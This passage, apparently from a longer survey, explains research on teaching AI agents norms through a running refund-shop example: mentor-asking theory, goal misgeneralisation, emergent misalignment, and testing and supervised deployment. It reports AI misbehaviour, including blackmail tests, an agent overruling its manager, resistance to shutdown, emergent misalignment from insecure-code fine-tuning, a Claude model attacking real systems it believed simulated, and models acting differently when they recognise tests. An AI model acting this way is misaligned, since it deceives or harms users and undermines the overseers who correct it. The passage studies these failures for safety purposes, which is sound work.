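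Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. If each conflicting example multiplies the odds of the profit motive by 1.1, then 164 of them multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about 6 million. Documents can settle a question that the examples leave open, but they are unlikely to outweigh examples that consistently support a different answer. In the refund shop's log of 3,000 conversations, 2% would be 60, and one careless clerk could easily produce that many. The shop therefore still has to check its demonstrations, however well it explains the rules.

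The agentic misalignment test was less sensitive but showed the same trend. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the specification, harmful actions by the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%. Without midtraining, the rate was 65%, so the documents still provided considerable protection. At 20% contradictory examples, the midtrained model reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were contradictory.

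The researchers also tested whether documents can teach rules that the examples never demonstrate, since a shop's log will lack some of the situations its rules cover. Their charter had seven clauses, and the examples demonstrated only five. Training on the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the documents described these two clauses without any worked cases. Documents therefore help with rules that are missing from the log, but the shop should stage cases for the important ones. Most of these findings come from single training runs in a simple invented world, and the researchers acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods.

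Developers can also reward good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved dozens of measures of good conduct. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. Explanations may therefore be only one way to make good conduct generalise.

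### Whether the stated reasons drive behaviour

A model that gives good reasons may not act on them, just as a clerk can recite a privacy policy and still give out someone's address. The model could learn good conduct and good explanations as separate skills. The best evidence that reasons affect conduct comes from experiments that change the reasons but keep the demonstrated decisions the same. In the cheese experiment, the reasons determined which value the model adopted, though this effect varied greatly in the replication. In Anthropic's experiment, adding ethical discussion to the refusals reduced harmful actions from 15% to 3%.

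Other results show that a model can endorse or explain a rule and still break it. After the trading clerk switched to the cheapest crew, it continued to endorse the charter in conversation about as often as before. In a related experiment, a model that reasons before it answers sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Kutasov and colleagues found a subtler inconsistency in their models, which gave different answers about values when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5 still does this. A shop should therefore judge its agent by what it does when the woman asks for her former husband's address, and give little weight to how well it explains the rule.

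Recent models' perfect scores need similar caution. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the company's blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, had trained on scenarios resembling the test, so its score is weak evidence of how it would behave in new situations. A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model passes 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. And once every model has a perfect score, the test can't show whether the next change in training helps.

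Kutasov and colleagues worked with Anthropic's own models, training system and tests, and note that other developers may get different results. Anthropic also says its audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Khursheed and colleagues cite a less extreme failure from 2026, in which a Claude model continued to attack real computer systems after reasoning that they were simulated.

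## Letting the learner ask a mentor

However well the shop explains its rules, the agent will meet claims that neither the rules nor the examples settle, such as a refund on a gift card from a closed branch. It can then ask a mentor, here a clerk or manager, instead of guessing, but an agent that asks about every claim saves nobody any work.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

An agent learning by trial and error whether it may give a caller an address would have to give out addresses and see what happened. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this difficulty in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever. The agent can't tell which is which until it has chosen, and it can't undo the choice.

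Most theory of online learning, in which a system learns while it works, avoids this problem by averaging. Regret is the gap between the learner's performance and a reference policy's, and a learner usually counts as successful if its regret per round approaches zero. An agent that disclosed 1,000 addresses in its first million conversations and 10,000 in its first 100 million would be on track to meet this standard, because its error rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%.

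For irreversible mistakes, we need the probability of getting through every round. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster in each round, its chance of avoiding disaster for 1,000 rounds is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To have a 99% chance over the same 1,000 rounds, it would need to avoid disaster with a probability of 99.999% in each one.

### Keep asking or fail

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model around this product. In round t, the agent observes an input xₜ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability that action yₜ avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes this payoff, since people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. If mₜ is the mentor's action, the regret after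 T rounds is

R_T = μ₁(x₁, m₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, m_T) − μ₁(x₁, y₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

For example, if the payoff in each of 1,000 rounds is 99.999% for the mentor and 99.9% for the agent, the regret is 0.990 − 0.368 = 0.622. The aim is for regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds. An agent with a careless mentor could have low regret and still cause a disaster, so the mentor should almost always be safe.

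The agent also needs a way to apply what it learns in one case to another. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar case is nearly as safe as taking the mentor's action for the current one. The difference in payoff is at most L times the distance between the two cases, for some constant L. If a clerk refused to tell a husband when his wife's parcel would arrive, refusing to tell her brother should be about as safe. But claims for £199 and £201, on either side of the limit, look alike and need different actions. The assumption holds for them only if the distance measure puts them far apart, perhaps by including whether the claim exceeds the limit.

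Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, an agent that asks for help less and less often has a worst-case expected regret that approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid. To prove this, they divide the inputs into many sections and choose the safe action in each section independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

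Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 equal sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question, so the agent has to guess there and acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. If L is 1 and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each wrong action adds an average of only 1 in 40,000 to the risk of catastrophe. But over all the rounds, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

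The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class has a finite VC dimension. With two possible actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class offers every combination of actions. The class "send every claim above some amount to a manager" has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it sends a £100 claim to the manager and keeps a £300 one. The inputs must also not be too concentrated on a few values, but this condition isn't needed if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity. Under either set of assumptions, an algorithm exists whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero as T grows.

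### How the algorithm chooses its questions

The algorithm starts with a list of candidate policies, all with the same weight, and then does the following in each round:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and considers the action that candidate proposes.
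3. It looks through its earlier questions for the most similar case in which the mentor took that same action. If even this case is too different, it asks. If not, it takes the proposed action.

Suppose the chosen candidate proposes to refund the gift card. If clerks have only ever approved refunds for goods, even the nearest approved case is very different, so the agent asks the mentor. The weights limit how often the agent acts wrongly, and the comparison with earlier cases limits the harm each wrong action can do. DAgger, by contrast, trains the learner on situations that its own mistakes produce, so it is safer in simulation than on live claims.

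In this first model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper adds rewards and lets actions change later states, sometimes permanently. It defines regret by comparing the total rewards the mentor and the agent earn when each runs separately from the same starting point. A weaker definition would count an agent in "Hell" as a success if it did as well as anyone could there.

The proof splits this regret into two parts: the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the agent's own states. Let C be an upper limit on the agent's total extra risk across all rounds, for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions. If the agent can earn at most 1 point per round, its total regret is at most (T + 1)C. With 1,000 rounds and C = 0.01, the agent earns at most about 10 points less than the mentor.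 As T grows, C and therefore the regret per round shrink to zero, and the agent again asks less and less often.

This can take an extremely long time. Over T rounds, the limits on both regret and the number of questions grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. With ten dimensions, halving the guaranteed maximum rate of asking takes about 4.2 million (2²²) times as many rounds. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs to recognise unfamiliar states perfectly. They expect that starting from recorded data, which the refund shop has in its log, would help considerably.

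### Assuming the worst

In an earlier design, the agent decides when to ask by considering what might go wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that holds many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. It selects the most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total probability, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

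For example, a caller wants to know when an order will arrive, and the agent has three models of who is calling:

| Model | Probability | Value of answering | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A relative | 27% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A stalker | 3% | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximised the average would answer, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.66, which is more than 0.6. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first two models and declines, because answering could be worth only 0.1. With β = 0.6, it would consider only the first model and answer.

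Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero. This is compatible with the impossibility result above because Cohen and Hutter consider one fixed world as the number of steps grows without limit, whereas Plaut and colleagues pick a new worst case for each number of rounds.

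They also prove that β can be set so that, with a probability as high as the designer likes, the agent never causes an event from a chosen class unless the mentor has already caused it. The designer doesn't have to describe the event, which is useful for a shop that can't list every kind of privacy breach. However, one careless disclosure by a clerk would end the protection against that kind of disclosure.

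The true world must be among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable in general. The performance guarantee also compares the two policies from wherever the agent has ended up, so Plaut and colleagues classify it with results that don't count earlier errors against the agent.

### Assistance games and the value of an answer

An agent may also have reason to ask because it doesn't know exactly what people want. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) credit Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) with independently introducing assistance games. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, a person and an AI system both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is, so the system has to learn it from what the person does. Asking is then useful when the answer could change the system's next action.

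Suppose a customer returns shoes with a loose sole, and the refund agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the manager would count this as a fault. Refunding a fault is worth 20 points, refunding normal wear costs 60, and refusing scores 0. Asking the manager takes up time worth 5 points. The agent's options have these expected scores:

- Pay: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4.
- Refuse: 0.
- Ask, then follow the answer: 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11.

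The agent should ask. If it were 95% sure there was a fault, paying would score 16 and asking 14, so it should pay without asking. With these numbers, asking is best when the probability of a fault is between 25% and about 92%.

The same reasoning can make a system accept being stopped. In the off-switch game, a related model, the system lets a person switch it off because it treats that decision as evidence about the reward. If the manager tells the agent not to pay, the agent should conclude that paying is probably a mistake.

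### When the agent is confidently wrong

This reason to defer disappears if the agent is sure of the wrong answer. Suppose it is 99% sure that a loose sole is a fault, but the manager would agree only half the time. The agent estimates that an answer from the manager would gain it 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 points, much less than the 5 points deducted for asking, so it makes the payment without asking. Making the payment actually scores 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −20 on average, while asking would have scored 5.

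The agent may even overrule the manager. Suppose the manager says "don't pay", and the agent assumes that she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault falls from 99% to

(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 84%.

Paying still has an expected score of about 7, so the agent would pay against her instructions. An agent that started at 80% would drop to 17% and refuse. A misspecified reward can cause this kind of false confidence, and more data may only make the agent surer of its mistake.

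One response is to make the agent ask some questions however confident it is, as the first step of Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does. If the refund agent asked about a random 5% of claims, it would have a 95% chance of asking at least once in 60 claims about loose soles. Half the answers would contradict its estimate. Without such questions, it might never learn that the estimate is wrong. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an agent that learns a person's private preferences mainly from overrides, which can happen only after it has asked, so an agent that wrongly stops asking loses its main source of correction.

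Another reply is to avoid basing deference on uncertainty. Software that enforces the £200 limit does this, since it doesn't use the agent's estimate. Overman and Bayati cite a more general approach by Nayebi (2025), which ranks an agent's goals in strict order and provably makes it accept correction without any uncertainty about preferences. They also cite a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist being switched off, so uncertainty about the reward isn't always enough to make an agent defer.

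### Learning when to check in

Overman and Bayati reward an agent for checking in at the right times. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a second policy that chooses, at each step, whether the agent should act alone ("play") or check in ("ask"). At the same moment, a person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The person can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. The agent and the person share a reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and for overseeing.

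If any way of working together is completely safe, the safe one with the lowest oversight burden is an equilibrium among the safe ones, meaning that neither side can reduce the burden alone without making the arrangement unsafe. Overman and Bayati also give conditions under which the agent's gain from acting alone can't leave the person worse off. A shared reward meets these conditions because whatever benefits one benefits the other. The harder problem for a shop is writing the list of unsafe actions. If the list omits a kind of disclosure, the agent has no reason to ask about it.

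The game also has bad equilibria. If the manager always trusts the agent, asking lowers the agent's payoff and changes nothing else, so the agent never asks. If the agent never asks, the manager gains nothing by overseeing. Neither can improve the outcome alone, even when the next action is dangerous. Reviewer fatigue could push a team into this equilibrium.

In the experiments, the two sides learned to cooperate. One experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant with tools gets incomplete instructions, such as being asked to place a first trade without being told the amount or whether to buy or sell. Two separately trained versions of a language model with 30.5 billion parameters played the agent and the person. Over ten training runs, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. These figures measure whether the agent asked when it should, which is closer to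 norm-following than task success is. But the researchers had marked in advance which situations were risky, and no real person took part. A real person may be harder to cooperate with than a model trained on the same reward as the agent.

### Whether language agents ask in time

Without special training, language models often fail to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one benchmark on which ten models asked too little, especially in longer conversations, and another on which agents tended to invent missing details for their tools instead of asking for them. For example, a refund agent might make up an order number.

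In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about those facts. With all the facts, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing facts, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved just under 40%. On the software tasks, no model solved much more than a tenth.

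These scores make the models' judgement look somewhat worse than it was, because failing to ask about one missing fact is enough to fail a task. In the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts. At that rate, if it had found each fact independently, it would have found all four in a typical task only 14% of the time. Still, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing facts. The agents also had to start work before they could know what to ask. When Opus 4.6 could read the task but not explore the database, it asked about only 11% of the missing facts, so requiring agents to ask all their questions at the start would not have solved the problem.

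Asking late has drawbacks too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at set points in a task, without waiting for them to ask. The table shows the share of tasks on one benchmark that agents completed within three attempts. "Goal" means the instructions left out what to produce, and "input" means they left out which data to use.

| Missing information | Never given | At 90% | At 50% | At 30% | At 10% | From the start |
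|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Input | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Information about the goal helped far more at the beginning and had lost about three-quarters of its benefit by 30% of the way through. Some of these averages come from few tasks, so the exact values are uncertain. In a separate test where three models could ask on their own, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better.

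Missing rules and thresholds followed a different pattern. On a set of software tasks, agents that learned them 90% of the way through still succeeded more often than agents that never did (0.68 against 0.56). But these figures measure only task success, and a coding agent can rewrite code that breaks a rule, while a refund agent can't take back an address it has given out.

### Training agents to ask

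Prompting a model to ask when unsure may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to be useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes such generic questions to training that doesn't reward models for reducing uncertainty.

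Li, Wu and Meng therefore reward two skills separately. To teach the model when to ask, they add or subtract a bonus according to whether the request was ambiguous. To teach it what to ask, they reward each question by how much the user's reply raises the log probability of the correct answer, as measured by a second, fixed model. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, compared with about 0.10 if it rises only to 22%. On three sets of ambiguous questions, their 7-billion-parameter model did better than the best rival method, which used a larger model. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, using a reward for asking relevant questions and covering the missing facts. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work.

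A good question must also be one the other person can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that, in software tasks, answerable questions tended to be about behaviour the user could observe. Similarly, a customer with a damaged shoe can say whether the sole came away at the glue, but probably not whether the glue was defective.

In these training experiments, the model asks for facts that help it complete a task. For the refund agent, whom it asks can matter just as much. If a husband wants to know where his wife's parcel is, the agent could ask him whether she would mind, and he would probably say she wouldn't. The shop would need to train the agent to ask a manager or the wife instead, and penalise it for treating the husband's answer as permission.

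## Testing whether the intended norm was learned

An agent that is confident of the wrong rule has no reason to ask about it, so the shop has to find the mistake by testing. Suppose the Leeds branch sells only winter coats, all for more than £200, and no other branch sells anything so expensive. The large claims in the log are then exactly the claims from Leeds. The clerks sent these claims to a manager and settled the rest themselves.

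An agent trained on this log may have learned to escalate claims above £200, or claims from Leeds. Both rules match the clerks' decisions in every logged conversation, including those the shop set aside for checking, so an agent with the wrong rule could score 100%. The mistake will show when the York branch starts selling £400 boots and the agent refunds them without asking anyone. Software can prevent this mistake by enforcing the £200 limit, but it can't prevent the same kind of mistake about "normal wear".

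### Cases where the rules disagree

The agent may also have combined the two cues. It might escalate only claims that are both large and from Leeds, or any claim that is large or from Leeds. The table shows who would handle four test claims under each rule.

| Test claim | Above £200 | From Leeds | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £320, Leeds | manager | manager | manager | manager |
| £60, York | agent | agent | agent | agent |
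| £320, York | manager | agent | agent | manager |
| £60, Leeds | agent | manager | agent | manager |

All four rules give the same answers for the large Leeds claim and the small York claim, which resemble those in the log. Each rule gives a different pair of answers for the large York claim and the small Leeds claim, so the shop needs both. With the large York claim alone, it could not tell the intended rule from "either".

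Other details may also coincide with size, for example if all the large claims were for coats and arrived in winter. The shop can start with one large claim that has none of these other cues (£320 boots, York, July) and one small claim that has all of them (a £60 child's coat, Leeds, January). An agent that relies on any one of the other cues will get both wrong, and the shop can then change one detail at a time to find out which. The shop can also test claims for £195 and £205 to see where the agent draws the line, because a log with no claims between £140 and £230 is consistent with any limit in that range.

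These cases only cover cues that somebody thought of. Experiments with driving and video games show how easily a developer can miss one.

### Wrong causes and wrong goals

In causal confusion, a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained to imitate the driver with the dashboard in view can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driver's braking well, but when the policy drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian.

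De Haan and colleagues tested this in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. A clone trained with this information predicted held-out demonstrations better than one trained without it, but scored worse when it played. They cite an earlier driving study in which the policy that better predicted the expert's actions had nearly twice as many collisions.

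A refund log could contain a cue that, like the brake light, results from the decision the agent is meant to learn. Suppose the software marks a claim "awaiting manager" as soon as a clerk escalates it, and the log records the screen just after that. The agent may learn to escalate only claims that are already marked. To check, the shop can add or remove the mark by hand and see whether the agent's decision changes. De Haan and colleagues use the same idea in their remedy. They train a network that can ignore any subset of its inputs, then ask the expert about the situations where the resulting policies disagree most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger.

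Learning from rewards doesn't prevent the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one intended. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

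A pass rate can hide this failure unless it is compared with a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% just by running into it. The trained agent therefore achieved only 3.63 of the possible 44.50 percentage points of improvement, or about 8%. The refund shop needs a similar baseline. If 80% of its large test claims come from Leeds, an agent that escalates only claims from Leeds will handle 80% of the large claims correctly.

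Developers can also search automatically for situations that reveal whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that goal misgeneralisation becomes less likely when training concentrates on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent with the wrong goal does badly where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so the search tends to find those situations.

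### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on one task can also change how it behaves in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user requested Python code and the assistant always replied with code containing security holes, which the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it began its reply with "AIs are inherently superior to humans," according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

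One of the two control datasets paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users explicitly requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither appeared to cause broad misalignment, which suggested that the misalignment came from slipping in security holes unasked rather than from writing insecure code as such.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code on four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

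| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Qwen3 lost 32 points after training on insecure code and 11 after training on secure code. The secure-code control suggests that the security holes did not cause the whole decline. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a broad knowledge test, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

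The effect is not universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated it in GPT-4o, where misaligned behaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on a deception benchmark. But only two of 12 open models showed the effect in both training runs.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that models learn to imitate many characters from general text, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character because this makes the insecure replies more probable, and the model takes on the character's other behavior too. To test this, they separated GPT-4o's internal activity into features and found one associated with the speech of morally questionable characters. Raising that feature's activity made the original model give misaligned answers, and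 lowering it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model's whole character changes. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test prompt was to the training data. The less similar a prompt was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice). Models that were only told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, weakened the effect by 52.5% on average. Both accounts could be partly right, since prompts that resemble the training data might bring out the malicious character more strongly.

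Whatever the cause, the size of the effect is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others. If p is the rate in the trained subject and q the rate in another, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and α and β depend on the two subjects. If α were −1 and β were 0.6, for example, a 50% rate in the trained subject would go with 16% in the other, and a 10% rate with about 4%. Changing common settings such as the learning rate mostly moved models along the same line, so those settings reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned in the trained subject. Updating only the last few layers of the network made the line shallower for unsafe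 advice, though not for excessive flattery.

### Repairs that can hide the problem

Emergent misalignment may be harder to reverse than some results suggest. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, and *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing as little as 5% of carefully selected safety data into training worked well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the quick recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training replies. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered.

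More worryingly, a repair can stop a model from giving misaligned answers on the usual tests but not on other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Similarly, when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations, at most 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 25.0% were when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

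One of the original controls was also less reliable than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code written for legitimate purposes behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

The shop should therefore test its agent on matters unrelated to refunds, such as whether to hide an error from a manager or how to dispose of a damaged battery. It should also ask the same questions in the format of a refund claim, because that format may trigger a fault the agent learned from the log.

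### A testing procedure

Before running any tests, the shop should write down the rival rules, the answer each one implies, and the answer a manager wants. It should score whether the agent followed the norm separately from whether the agent settled the claim, and keep the test cases out of later training.

**Held-out situations** show whether a rule extends beyond the examples. A random sample of the log shares all the log's coincidences, so the shop should hold out a whole category, such as every request from an employer. Kutasov and colleagues' results on held-out scenarios suggest that good scores close to the training data may not carry over. For situations unrelated to the task, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. It excludes items on the subject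 of the fine-tuning data and measures ability and refusals separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in different ways, so the shop should report each kind of breach separately.

To test whether the agent relies on irrelevant cues, the shop can change surface details such as the customer's name, the branch or the writing style, and the decision should stay the same. The shop should then change only the fact that matters, such as whether the caller placed the order, and the decision should change. An agent that refuses everyone gets one of the two cases in this second test right, so the shop should count the pairs in which the agent gets both right.

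Cases where the goal and the norm conflict show which one the system follows. In these cases, breaking the norm should be the quickest way to settle the claim or please the customer. The shop can raise the pressure gradually, from a polite request for an address to a threat to cancel a £5,000 order. Each case also needs a version in which the same action is permitted.

**Long tasks** reveal failures that build up or depend on earlier steps. A caller might fail the identity check at step 3, chat about shoes, and ask for the address at step 18. If the agent refuses the same request at step 4 but grants it at step 18, the length of the task is probably part of the problem. The shop should examine every action in the run, since an agent could look up a stranger's order and still end with a refusal.

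Repeated runs reveal occasional failures. An agent that breaches a norm in 10% of runs of a case has a 90% chance of passing a single run, but only a 35% chance of passing all ten. Suppose 20 cases run ten times each produce 20 breaches. If two cases fail every time, the agent has probably learned a wrong rule for them, whereas if every case fails once, it is unreliable across all of them. Retraining can also change the result. With one of Dubiński and colleagues' prompts, some training runs produced a model that never showed the unwanted behaviour, while others produced one that showed it 90% of the time. The shop should therefore repeat the tests after every retraining.

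**A comparison with experts** shows whether the tests are sound. Clerks who did not supply the training data should handle the same cases, and a manager should judge all the answers without knowing whose they are. If good clerks disagree about a case, the agent's answer is weak evidence either way until the manager settles what the norm requires. The original model should take the tests too, because a refusal it gave before training is no evidence that the agent learned from the clerks. A language model can help with the scoring, but a person should read every apparent breach and a sample of the apparent passes. In Li and colleagues' study, the judge model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.6 with people's.

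### When the agent recognises a test

All of these results are weaker evidence if the agent can tell it is being tested, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model's beliefs about its situation can matter in practice. Khursheed and colleagues give the example of a Claude model that mistook real computer systems for simulated ones.

Suppose the agent passes 300 staged privacy requests, which would normally put its failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If it recognised 270 of them as staged, only the other 30 show how it treats requests it believes are genuine. Its failure rate on such requests could still be nearly 10%. The shop usually won't know how many requests the agent recognised, so it can't correct the figure. It can base staged requests on real claims to make them more realistic, but it also needs to check how the agent behaves with real customers.

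## Supervised practice on real work

Supervised practice lets the shop see how its agent treats real customers while a clerk can still catch mistakes. The agent usually only watches at first, then drafts replies, then acts with approval, and finally acts while a clerk can interrupt.

### From watching to acting

While the agent only watches, it reads each live claim and records what it would do. A clerk who can't see this record handles the claim, and a reviewer later compares the two decisions. When they differ, either the agent or the clerk made a mistake, or the refund terms don't settle the case. The clerk's decision also serves as a new demonstration for the agent. But the customer always responds to the clerk, so the agent never has to deal with the results of its mistakes. Its replies can't harm anyone at this stage, although the shop has given one more system access to customer data.

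When the agent drafts a reply, the clerk sees the full text, edits it and sends it. The agent can learn what to change by comparing its draft with the sent reply. The main danger is that the draft can influence the clerk. A clerk writing to the husband from scratch would probably not mention his wife's order, but might overlook half a sentence about it in a polite and otherwise correct draft.

When approval is required, the agent can operate the shop's software, but a clerk must approve its actions before they take effect. Approved actions affect what the customer does next, so the agent now gets on-policy data. The clerk may see only "refund £60" and a short summary, and can still approve a bad action. Some steps may not need approval. If the agent can look up orders freely, it can open a stranger's order before anyone reviews what it is doing. Several replies that each look harmless can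 also add up to a breach, for example if one confirms an order, the next names the courier and a third gives the delivery day.

In the last arrangement, the agent acts immediately while a clerk watches. The agent gets complete records of its own conduct, but a lack of interruptions is only weak evidence that it behaved well, because the clerk may have been reading another conversation. Interruption also can't prevent harm that happens faster than the clerk reacts. A clerk can stop a refund that takes an hour to process, but not a message that has already disclosed an address. The shop should keep requiring approval for messages like that, even if the agent handles everything else alone.

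### Blocking dangerous actions

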